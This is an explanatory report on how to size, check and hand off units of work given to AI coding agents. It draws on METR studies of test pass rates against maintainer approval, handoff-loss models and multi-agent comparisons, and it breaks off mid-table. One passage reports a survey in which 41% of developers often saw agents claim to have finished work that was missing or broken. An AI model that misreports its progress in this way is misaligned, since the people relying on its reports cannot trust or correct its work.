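A team can separate the fixed and hourly parts of this cost by timing the briefing and checking for units of two lengths. Suppose they cost $70 on average for 4-hour units and $100 for 10-hour units. The extra six hours add $30, or $5 an hour, which leaves a fixed part of $50. This is the split that brought the best size down to about 7 hours. The averages should include rejected attempts. The short and long units should be similar kinds of work, because otherwise the difference may only reflect people delegating their simplest work in the largest pieces.

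### What automatic tests miss

Automatic tests cut the cost of checking to almost nothing, but they miss a lot.

METR (2025) compared two ways of scoring the same work. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks that had each taken the maintainers of two large open-source projects between 20 minutes and four hours. For the algorithmic score, METR ran the original human author's tests, which the agent could not see. For the holistic score, METR's staff judged whether the project could merge the change without substantial further work.

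The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. The staff read 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had documentation problems, three had formatting or typing problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the original tests had not caught. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the tasks had taken the maintainers.

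Apart from faults in core function, the problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Even a test suite that is good at finding wrong answers therefore provides almost no information about missing documentation or brittle code. These two projects have unusually strict standards, and many of the same faults would not matter in a throwaway script.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three open-source projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that uses tests to grade solutions. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 had attempted 95 of the issues, and 265 of their solutions had passed. The maintainers reviewed these solutions and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They would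 have merged only 68% of the human-written changes. METR used this 68% as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, for reasons that included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the issue.

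These results imply a miss rate, the share of failed units that a check wrongly accepts. The tests passed about 56% of all attempts. Subtracting the 24-point gap leaves about 32% that should have passed, so 68% should have failed. The tests accepted 24 of those 68 points, which is a miss rate of 35%. Without the adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, the gap is 35 points and the miss rate is 44%. The miss rate would be lower for a team that cares only about whether the code works, since some of the rejections concerned only quality.

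The stricter standard also shortens the horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainers' approval. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, but METR considers the large gap between them its most solid finding about horizons.

A team's own log can overstate an agent's horizon in the same way. If an agent has a true horizon of 16 hours and a constant hazard, but the check misses 30% of failures, half of all 29-hour units will pass the check, and the log will show a horizon of 29 hours.

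METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic tools they normally have. All five models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI points out in an analysis of coding benchmarks that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because people wrote them for one specific change and not for every valid solution. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. Wrong rejections waste money but don't damage the result. If a check rejected 10% of good units, the 10-hour plan would cost $1,371 instead of $1,234.

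An agent's own report cannot replace a check. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

### Hidden failures in the 40-hour project

Suppose the check in the running example misses 30% of failures, whatever the size of the unit, and the agent redoes every unit the check rejects. An attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails and still passes the check with probability *m*(1 − *p*), where *m* is the miss rate. The share of accepted units that are sound is then

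*p* / (*p* + *m*(1 − *p*))

and a project of *n* units is free of hidden failures with that probability raised to the power *n*. With a 16-hour horizon and a constant hazard:

| Unit length | Expected cost, perfect check | Expected cost, 30% missed | Free of hidden failures, 30% missed | Free of hidden failures, 10% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4,595 | $4,535 | 59.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 hours | $2,617 | $2,548 | 58.5% | 83.5% |
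| 5 hours | $1,490 | $1,389 | 57.1% | 82.6% |
| 10 hours | $1,234 | $1,061 | 54.7% | 81.0% |
| 20 hours | $1,427 | $1,010 | 50.0% | 77.2% |
| 40 hours | $2,828 | $1,180 | 41.7% | 68.2% |

Going from four 10-hour units to 40 one-hour units more than quadruples the cost and raises the chance of a sound project by about four percentage points. Splitting the work further would not help, because that chance approaches a limit of 59.5% as the units shrink. The agent can still go wrong at any point in the 40 hours of work, and the check misses three failures in ten.

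An unreliable check makes large units look misleadingly cheap, because it accepts many failures that a reliable check would send back. The bill for a single 40-hour unit falls from $2,828 to $1,180. A manager who looked only at the bill would choose 20-hour units and deliver a flawed project half the time.

The best size therefore depends on how much harm a flawed project does. If the harm is $5,000, 10-hour units are still the cheapest in the table. At $20,000, 5-hour units are cheapest, but by less than 2%. Improving the check has a much larger effect. Lowering the miss rate from 30% to 10% on the same four 10-hour units raises the chance of a sound project from 55% to 81%.

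One way to do that is to add a second check. If it also misses 30% of failures, independently of the first, only 9% get past both. If the second check costs $50 for each result the first accepts, the four-unit plan costs about $1,400 and ends with no hidden failures 83% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, because two test suites written from the same misunderstood requirement will accept the same wrong result. Tests and a reviewer who reads for quality make a better pair, since METR's results suggest that they catch different faults.

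### Whether small units are easier to check

Smaller units can be worth their extra cost if they lower the miss rate. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of failures in 10-hour units but only 10% in 2-hour units. Switching to 2-hour units then raises the chance of a sound project from 55% to 84% and adds about $1,530 to the cost. The switch is worthwhile only if a flawed project would do more than about $5,300 of harm.

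No study of agent-written code seems to have measured how the share of faults reviewers catch varies with the size of the change, though it seems natural that they would catch a larger share in smaller changes. METR's two studies fit this idea loosely. In one, the human versions of the changes averaged about 17 lines, and maintainers would have merged roughly half of the passing solutions. In the other, the human versions averaged more than 500 lines, and no solution was ready to merge. But the reviewers and models also differed, and solutions in the study of larger changes needed tests and documentation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

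Developers behave as if small tasks were easier to check. In the interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), people working on production software usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks. One participant said these took the agent a "few dozen seconds to a minute". Another let the agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on prototypes, where a hidden fault does less harm.

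Short units can also be harder to judge. In *The quality of AI-assisted software depends on unit of work management*, Raykar argues that people must be able to understand each checkpoint, and prefers units that deliver something a user would recognise to items on a technical to-do list. This is a practitioner's opinion, without measurements, but the reasoning is sound. A reviewer can try out a finished login page, but two hours of changes to the database layer beneath it may produce nothing visible, so the reviewer has to imagine how later work will use them.

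A team can estimate its own miss rate by rechecking a sample of accepted units much more carefully. In the 24-unit log, the team accepted 14 units and rejected 10. If an audit of the 14 found three hidden failures, the check would have missed three of 13 total failures, or 23%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 54%. The audit would also lower the local horizon, and that change matters more for planning than the uncertain miss rate. With 11 real successes instead of 14, the same fit gives a horizon of about 9 hours instead of 16.

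### When to review

If a person can review a long piece of work only a few times, the reviews should probably not come late. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, derive a rule for scheduling them. In their model, an agent builds something in *T* stages, and a person who knows what the result should look like reviews it at *K* of those stages. After each review, the agent revises everything it has made so far. The best schedule minimizes the sum of the expected error in the final product and the cost of the reviews.

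The derivation rests on five assumptions:

- What a later stage requires doesn't depend on the agent's unreviewed drafts.
- The expected error of a new stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
- That error grows with every further stage.
- A review reduces the error in the stages it covers to a fixed fraction.
- Each review costs more the later it comes, because the reviewer has more to read.

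Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews should never shrink as the work proceeds. For example, with ten stages and three reviews, if reviews are effective and the reading cost is moderate, they should come after stages 1, 4 and 9. If the reading cost rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very beginning. The rule does not cover the stretch after the last review, and Luo and Ding suggest placing a final review at the end in practice.

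In Luo and Ding's mathematics, the rule results entirely from later reviews taking more effort, though they also explain it by saying that early feedback quickly narrows down what the agent might do. They prove that when reviewing takes no effort, the gaps between reviews differ by at most one stage. The gaps would also even out if the reviewer had to read only the material added since the last review, as often happens with code. The rule therefore applies best to a report or design that someone has to reread in full each time, and less well to a series of units that are accepted separately.

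They tested six schedules on two tasks. In the first, an agent wrote the related-work section for each of 40 machine-learning papers, knowing only the title and abstract. In the second, an agent built ten web pages, each from a short prompt, with a detailed design document hidden from it. Language models played both the human reviewer and the judge who scored the results from 1 to 10. They measured the reviewer's reading in the first task by the number of tokens read, and in the second by the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place.

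| Reviews after stages | Writing: reading cost | Writing: quality | Web pages: reading cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

Three reviews on any schedule were much better than none. Three late reviews cost the most to read, and on the web pages they gave clearly worse results than three evenly spread ones. Luo and Ding consider the results to agree with their rule, because the gaps between reviews never shrank in any of the schedules with the best trade-offs between quality and cost.

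The experiments are good evidence against saving all the reviews for the end, but they don't show how quickly the gaps between reviews should grow. The differences in writing quality among the five reviewed schedules are within the margin of error, as is the best web-page schedule's lead over the evenly spread one. Four of the five schedules also satisfy the rule, including the evenly spread one, whose gaps are 2, 3 and 3 stages.

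Moving the checks slightly earlier adds little to the cost in the running example. Units of 7, 9, 11 and 13 hours would cost $1,253 with perfect checks, compared with $1,234 for four equal units. The extra $19 lets the manager find out three hours earlier whether the agent has misread the brief.

### What correction along the way adds

People who talk to an agent while it works can correct it before it finishes a unit of work. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of real sessions with coding agents. When users asked the agent to write or change code, it worked for 6.3 minutes at a time on average and stopped to ask a question in 6.8% of its turns, compared with 3.5 minutes and 2.7% when they asked it to explain or test code. Users also interrupted and objected more often when the agent was writing code.

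Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, suggests that such correction might extend the horizon a great deal. The January 2026 report compared success rates in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai with those of requests through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Each API request in the data was a single exchange, so nobody could correct the result. The data came from November 2025, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

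Through the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In conversations, success fell much more slowly, and extending the line put the 50% point at about 19 hours. METR's benchmark put the same model's 50% point at about 2 hours. Anthropic suggests that success fell more slowly in conversations because they break a complex task into smaller steps and let the user correct the course after each one.

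Correction may account for only part of the more than fivefold difference in horizon, because users choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Anthropic notes that they bring tasks they are more confident will work, which raises the success rate on long tasks if they attempt only the promising ones. Companies also send work that suits automation to the API, while people in conversations pick work that benefits from going back and forth, and nobody gave the same tasks to both groups.

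Users' skill also complicates the comparison. Anthropic (2026) later reported that people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10% higher success rate, and that their choice of tasks and their country didn't explain the difference. The measurements are also limited because Claude itself judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken, and the 19-hour figure comes from extending a straight line.

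A constant hazard with a 3.5-hour horizon would predict 91% success on half-hour tasks, but Anthropic observed only about 60% in its API data for tasks under an hour. Much of the failure in that data evidently has little to do with length, and may come from vague requests or missing context. Splitting such tasks would not remove the cause, but a better brief or a timely correction might.

Those corrections also take up the user's time. A 19-hour task that succeeds after a dozen exchanges may have needed as much human attention as several separate briefs and checks, but success rates don't count that time. A team could test how much correction helps on its own work by randomly assigning similar tasks to either an uninterrupted run or a run with one scheduled conversation halfway through, and recording both the result and the minutes the person spent.

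## Where to cut, and what is lost between units

The cost of the 40-hour project changes little near the best unit size, so the manager can put the cuts where the work divides most easily. The cost formula doesn't account for where the cuts fall, because it assumes that a fresh agent is as well prepared as the agent it replaces. In practice, the fresh agent has less old material to read, which tends to reduce its errors, but it doesn't know what the previous agent learned but left out of the summary.

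### What a fresh start gains and loses

During a long run, an agent's context fills up with file listings, test output and abandoned attempts. Zhao's arithmetic experiments showed that even a little extra material can lower accuracy. A handoff replaces the accumulated context with a summary.

Long runs often contain unplanned handoffs. In *OneDayAgent*, when the context reaches 90% of its budget, the scaffold has the model summarize the earlier rounds and keeps only the original request and the latest actions in full. A 10-hour unit may go through this several times. With a planned cut, the manager can at least choose when it happens and read the summary.

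Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put the gain and the loss into one model. A task is a chain of steps, each a single call to a language model, and it succeeds only if every step does. A step that fails with probability ε has a loss of −ln(1 − ε), which is almost the same as ε when ε is small. These losses add up over the task, and the chance that the whole task succeeds is e^(−total loss). In the simplest version, a step's loss rises in a straight line with the length of the context:

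loss of a step = *g*₀ + λ · (tokens in the context)

Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose plausible values rather than measuring them. Some of the letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| *g*₀ | Loss of a step with an empty context | 0.002 |
| λ | Extra loss per token of context | 0.000005 |
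| *c*₀ | Length of the task statement | 1,000 tokens |
| *k* | Tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| *s* | Length of the summary a fresh agent receives | 300 tokens |
| *h* | Handoff loss: the extra loss from having a summary instead of the full history, apart from the effect of context length | 0.02 |

A fresh agent gets about 1% of its first transactions wrong. If one agent works through the whole ledger, its error rate reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th.

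Now suppose that each agent handles *m* transactions before handing off. On average, a step carries material from about *m*/2 earlier steps by the same agent, which adds λ*km*/2 to its loss. There is one handoff for every *m* steps, which adds *h*/*m* per step. Longer units increase the first amount and reduce the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of steps per agent is

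*m* = √(2*h*/(λ*k*))

For the ledger this is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5, so each agent should handle four or five transactions. The formula resembles Young's rule for computer checkpoints. Its factor of 2 arises in a similar way, because a step carries half a unit's worth of old material on average.

The model gives these chances of reconciling a whole ledger correctly, with no checks along the way:

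| Transactions per agent | Ledger of 20 | Ledger of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 12% |
| 5 | 71% | 16% |
| 10 | 67% | 12% |
| 20 | 57% | 5% |
| 100 | | 0.002% |

Anchan and Sen also calculated that handing off after every step is better than using a single agent once the number of steps exceeds 2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*), which is 21.5 here. A single agent is therefore slightly better for a ledger of 20 transactions, and one agent per transaction is better from 22 onwards. But agents that handle five transactions each do much better than either on the ledger of 20, so a coarser split may still be worth trying if a very fine one fails.

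### A test on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, the small OpenAI model that Zhao also used. Some transactions referred to others three to twelve steps back only by ID number, so the agent had to find the amounts in its history or in a handoff note. One system used a single agent throughout, while the other used a fresh agent for every five transactions. Each outgoing agent wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens listing the balance, all open holds (amounts set aside for later release), and the last twelve transactions.

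The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% per step when its context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions on separate ledgers and then did the next five twice, once with the same agent and once with a fresh agent that had only the note. From these measurements the model predicted that splitting would win from a length of about 10 transactions. The actual comparison used 100 ledgers at each of three lengths:

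| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five per agent, predicted | Five per agent, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

These figures exclude percentage fees, because a fee calculated from a wrong balance is wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Splitting did better than using a single agent at all three lengths, and the predictions were within 9 percentage points of the results. On the longest ledgers, the single agent also read ten times as many tokens, since it reread its whole history at every step.

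The split system's figures are the real test of the error curve. The curve came from the single-agent runs, so its match with their success is less impressive. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. All three ledger lengths were well above 10 transactions, so the experiment doesn't show whether one agent would have beaten the split system on shorter ledgers.

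The estimated handoff loss of 0.036 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18. At 0.036, the formula gives 4.8 transactions per agent, close to the five Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand. At 0.18 it would give nearly 11, and at zero the best choice would be to hand off after every step. The experiment covered only one model and one task, with a single model call per step. A 10-hour unit of software work may involve hundreds of calls, and nobody has measured λ and *h* for such work. A manager can use the formula to decide whether to lengthen or shorten a unit, but not yet to set its length in hours.

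Notes that averaged 137, 183 and 255 tokens had estimated handoff losses of 0.077, 0.036 and 0.015. Going from the middle length to the longest reduced the estimated loss by 0.021, several times the roughly 0.003 added by carrying the extra 72 tokens through five steps. The intervals are too wide for the exact ratio to mean much, but a manager who is unsure whether to include a detail in a handoff note should probably include it.

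### When one agent is at least as good

If accuracy doesn't fall as the context grows, λ is zero and a fresh start gains nothing. A handoff can then only lose information, and Anchan and Sen prove that splitting a task never beats using one agent, however long the task is. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion from information theory. A summary can't contain more information about a task than the history it came from, so an agent that makes perfect use of its whole history can't benefit from receiving a summary instead. In their experiments on questions that require combining several facts, single agents matched or beat teams that used the same number of reasoning tokens. The teams did better only when Tran and Kiela heavily corrupted the text the agents had to read.

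The theorem covers only systems that receive no new information, so it isn't an argument against checks, where a test suite or a reviewer adds information that the agent didn't have. But it does mean that a manager needs a reason to change agents at a check. If the agent is still working well, it can continue with the same context after the tests pass.

Whether accuracy falls as context grows depends partly on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b 100 arithmetic problems, twice at each of five context lengths, with irrelevant text as padding. The share of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6% up to 63,000 tokens. But an instruction at the top also asked for the answer on a line in a particular format. The model included that line in all 200 responses at the shortest length but omitted it in 51 of the 200 at the longest. The number was correct in 47 of those 51.

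A program that reads only the formatted line would count all 51 as failures, though the model could still do the arithmetic. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would prevent most of these failures, but they didn't test it. If a long unit keeps failing because the agent stops following the acceptance conditions, repeating them late in the run is easier to try than splitting the unit again.

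Splitting a short task clears away little history and can greatly reduce the success rate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and the same computing budget for every system. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark, single agents succeeded 57% of the time on average and teams between 17% and 35%, a relative loss of 39% to 70%.

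One of the tasks was to make a stone wall. The single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. Looking up the recipe took a single action and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. Messages between the agents used budget that the single agent spent on the task.

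Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the task being sequential, but that can't be the whole explanation, because splitting helped on the ledger task, which is also strictly sequential. A likely difference is that the ledgers were long enough to overload one agent, and a short note held nearly everything the next agent needed.

Across the six benchmarks, adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software issues, teams did 2% to 15% worse than single agents. The evidence for a 45% threshold is weak, because each system attempted only 20 of the software issues and the statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results, but the threshold fits the general pattern. In the running example, an agent completes a 10-hour unit 65% of the time, so a team would probably add little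 unless the unit contains separate pieces.

### Errors at the boundaries

A split can also change where errors happen. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested this on value-added tax on cross-border sales. Each case requires five decisions: what kind of product was sold, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether an exemption applies, and whether the buyer must pay the tax instead of the seller (a "reverse charge"). Santos kept the model, tools and automatic checks the same and changed only how many workers shared the five decisions. Each system attempted each of 40 invented cases five times.

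| Workers | Division of the decisions | Accuracy | Accuracy with one false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five together | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| 2 | Product and country; the other three | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| 3 | Product; country; the other three | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| 5 | One decision each | 77.0% | 31.0% |

The two middle sizes did best, but neither met the standard Santos had set before seeing the results, which was to beat both the single worker and the five workers by a margin whose 95% interval excluded zero. Both beat the single worker by 11 points and the five workers by 6, but for two workers the interval for the 6-point margin ran from −0.5 to 12.5 points. Santos estimates that a proper test would need about 90 cases.

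The middle sizes also used more tokens than the single worker, so Santos gave an ordinary single agent a longer prompt with worked examples, which brought its token use close to that of the two workers. Its accuracy was 76.5%, 6.5 points below theirs, but the interval for this difference also included zero. Under the rule fixed in advance, Santos had to report that the larger token budget might explain the advantage. But the extra tokens had raised the single agent's accuracy by only one point, so budget doesn't look like the main reason.

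The location of the errors suggests why a middle size might work. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong runs first went wrong at the choice of country. With five workers, only 6 of the 46 wrong runs did. But 39 first went wrong at the reverse charge, where the last worker had to combine four records from other workers. In the middle sizes, one worker handled the last three decisions together, and the number of wrong runs fell to 34.

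The last column of the table shows that a false record lowers accuracy more in split systems than with a single worker. Santos replaced the record of one decision with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. The single worker lost 31.5 points of accuracy, while the split systems lost between 46 and 48.5. Most of the false records passed the automatic checks, which examined only format and consistency. The split systems eventually replaced the false record in about 78% of cases, but later workers had often already used it, and the replacement could also be wrong.

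The ledger experiment had the same problem with fees. In the split system, the error rate for fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, although no agent had a long history, because the agents were calculating fees from a wrong balance in the handoff note. Of the 146 fees Anchan and Sen checked that followed a correct balance, only 8 were wrong. A short, tidy note makes it easy to pass on a mistake, so someone or something has to check its contents, not just its format, before the next agent relies on it.

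In some cases a check is worth as much as a split. On 104 everyday requests, such as preparing a report from attached files, *OneDayAgent* compared its scaffold with and without each of them:

| Version | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor a final check | 77.1% | 28 minutes |
| Splitting only | 80.4% | 38 minutes |
| Final check and repair only | 80.4% | 30 minutes |
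| Both | 82.1% | 54 minutes |

The final check improved the score as much as splitting did, and it added about 2 minutes where splitting added about 10. The differences are small for 104 tasks, and a language model did the scoring. But when one agent can nearly manage the work, it makes sense to try a better check before adding cuts.

### Agents that work at the same time

Cuts between independent parts are the easiest to justify. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of a task with five such parts. An agent that does them one after another still has the text of the first four in its context when it reaches the fifth, though it needs none of it. Separate agents avoid this and can also work at the same time. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent could gain the same accuracy by clearing its context between parts.

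Kim and colleagues found their largest gains on this kind of work. On a financial analysis benchmark, a coordinated team of agents scored 63% and a single agent scored 35%, a relative gain of 81%. The team's members could study different sources, such as news and regulatory filings, at the same time.

Two companies appeared to disagree about such teams in June 2025. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that plans a search and sends several others to look for information in parallel. According to the passages Arize quotes, this system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from that of using nearly four times as many tokens.

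The same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued the opposite in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes Yan's two principles: agents should share their full records of work, not just individual messages, and actions carry implicit decisions, which lead to bad results when they conflict. Yan's example, as Floyd retells it in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, was a copy of the game Flappy Bird built by two agents that couldn't see each other's work. Their parts didn't match, and giving both agents the full task description didn't solve the problem, because a description can't settle every choice that comes up during the work.

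The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic had already written that teams of agents were a poor fit for work where agents must share context or depend on one another, and that most coding offers fewer truly parallel tasks than research. Agents reading different websites rarely interfere with each other, but agents writing parts of the same program keep making choices about names, style and unusual inputs that the others need to know.

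Cognition has since changed its position. Cognition (2026) reported in April that it had built a few kinds of multi-agent work into Devin. Yan's new rule is that several agents can contribute ideas and judgement as long as "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one of them makes changes. For example, a second agent with a clean context reviews the first agent's code. According to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, this reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, 58% of them severe. The figures don't show how many of those bugs the first agent would have found if asked to check its own work again.

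Cognition's *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* describes a coordinating agent that divides a large job among other agents. Each works on its own virtual machine and tests its own changes, and the coordinator then resolves any conflicts. Cognition says it divides jobs because, as in Anchan and Sen's model, the work gets worse as context accumulates in a single long session. Some of these jobs last a week and cover several pull requests, though ZenML notes that communication between the agents remains difficult.

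Anthropic's later guide, as summarised by gu-log, also recommends teams only when irrelevant material would fill up one agent's context, when work can run in parallel, or when parts of the work need specialised agents. Both companies sell agents and rely mostly on their own tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But it matches what Kim and colleagues found for finance and for crafting.

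### Choosing the places

A good place to cut is where a short artefact contains everything the next unit needs. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, the positions of the disks were enough, so even a million handoffs lost essentially nothing. The ledger notes worked well partly because Anchan and Sen knew no transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so a list of the last twelve transactions covered every reference. In most projects, nobody knows how far back the next agent will need to look. Passing on the files as well as the summary, as *OneDayAgent* does, lets the next agent look up details that the summary only mentions.

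A program or a person also has to be able to check the artefact at that point, because the next agent will usually treat it as correct. Two units that run at the same time shouldn't edit the same thing or make decisions that have to agree. If they share an interface, such as a file format, someone should settle it first and put it in both briefs.

Applied to a software project, these tests might give the following results:

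| Possible cut | What the next unit needs | Check at that point | Cut here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After defining a file format | The definition and some example files | A program validates the examples | Yes |
| Halfway through tracing a memory leak | Every explanation the agent has ruled out, and why | None until the leak is gone | No |
| After the data importer works | The code, its tests and known limits | Tests and a reviewer | Yes |
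| Between two halves of a redesign that edit the same files | Each choice the other half makes | Only after merging | No, one agent should do both |

Good places to cut are rarely evenly spaced, but uneven units cost little more than equal ones. Suppose the 40-hour project divides cleanly after 6, 19 and 26 hours, which gives units of 6, 13, 7 and 14 hours. With perfect checks, these cost $1,282 on average, compared with $1,234 for four equal units. But if the equal cuts fall in awkward places, and each new agent needs the equivalent of one hour of human time to work out what the last one was doing, the equal units cost $1,323, which is more than the uneven ones.

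If every possible cut is awkward, fewer cuts are better. With one hour of relearning per handoff, three equal units cost about the same as four. With two hours, three units cost about $1,400 and four cost $1,418.

It's hard for a team to measure the handoff loss on its own work. Anchan and Sen's method requires doing the same stretch of work twice, and even with 100 pairs they couldn't distinguish the loss from zero. It's much easier to record, for each rejected unit, whether the agent lacked something that an earlier agent or the manager knew. If this explains several failures at the same kind of cut, the team can first add the missing information to the note. If the list of additions keeps growing, the two units probably belong together.

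## What to do when a unit fails

After a check rejects a unit, the manager can rerun the same brief, rewrite it, split the unit, or have a person do the work. The cost formula covers only reruns and assumes that each is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. For units near the agent's horizon, a rerun is much less likely to succeed, so it's usually better to change something before trying again.

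### How often a second attempt works

METR's results for GPT-5 near its horizon, with about a third of tasks always solved, a third never solved and a third mixed, allow a rough calculation. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, and take 12 tasks, four of each kind. The first attempt fails on six of them: the four the agent never solves and two of the mixed ones. Rerunning those six produces one success on average, so a second attempt works 17% of the time. Only one of the five remaining tasks is mixed, so a third attempt works 10% of the time. After *n* failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

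1 / (2 · (2^*n* + 1))

which gives 6% for a fourth attempt. With independent attempts, every one of these figures would be 50%.

The 50% success rate on mixed tasks is a guess. If success rates on those tasks are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second attempt works 11% of the time and a third 6%. As a check, Zhao's fits to METR's repeated runs imply that, for the strongest models in that data, a second attempt at a task of horizon length succeeds between 7% and 22% of the time.

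The pattern isn't peculiar to GPT-5. The 83% of unanimous run sets that Nguyen and Fithian counted came from 26 models.

Two newer benchmarks show a similar division. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests agents on repairing software security weaknesses, and *Bank-World* (2026) tests them on banking workflows.

| Benchmark | Model | Attempts per task | Always solved | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
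| *CWE-bench* | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| *CWE-bench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| *Bank-World* | Opus | 8 | 6 | 11 | 8 |

"Never" here means never in a handful of attempts. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, points out that an agent with a one-in-ten chance on a task will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. But a manager gains little from knowing that such a task is possible in principle. In the study, the original agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs, and altered versions of it then succeeded in 10 of 664 further attempts at those tasks.

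Reruns do better on some kinds of work. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, an agent solved 11 of the 29 game tasks on its first attempt. A second attempt solved six of the remaining 18, but a third solved only one of the remaining 12.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) found more variation between runs. Models' scores for solving a task in all three attempts were a half to a third of their scores for solving it at least once. But many models also failed roughly half the tasks every time, so reruns aren't necessarily more useful. If an agent solves 50% of tasks at least once and 20% every time, the same kind of calculation gives a second attempt a 15% chance of succeeding after the first fails.

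Plain reruns have worked best on tasks the agents could nearly always do. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write programs that solve 81 optimization problems by a prescribed method. The first attempt failed in 119 of 972 cases. A fresh attempt solved 67 of those, or 56%, and another solved 16 of the remaining 52. Within ten attempts, the models solved all but nine cases. A rerun is therefore more promising if the log shows that the agent usually succeeds on very similar units.

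### When to stop repeating

Let *A* be the price of another attempt, *r* its chance of success, and *F* the cost of finishing the unit in the best other way. The attempt costs *A* and saves *F* with probability *r*, so it is worthwhile only if

*F* > *A* / *r*

With METR's thirds, a first rerun makes sense only if the alternative costs more than six times as much as an attempt. The multiple rises to ten for a second rerun and 18 for a third. Because *r* falls with every failure, a manager who has decided a rerun isn't worthwhile needn't consider another unless *F* changes.

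In the running example, an attempt at a 16-hour unit costs $260. If a person would do the unit for $100 an hour, or $1,600, one rerun is just worthwhile, because a first rerun makes sense when the person would cost more than $1,560. A second rerun isn't worthwhile, because the person would have to cost more than $2,600.

Splitting may be a cheaper alternative. The cost formula puts two 8-hour units at about $500, including their own retries. Suppose the split rescues the unit half the time and a person does the whole unit otherwise. The expected costs, including the first attempt, are then:

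| Plan after the first failure | Expected cost of the unit |
|---|---|
| A person does it | $1,060 |
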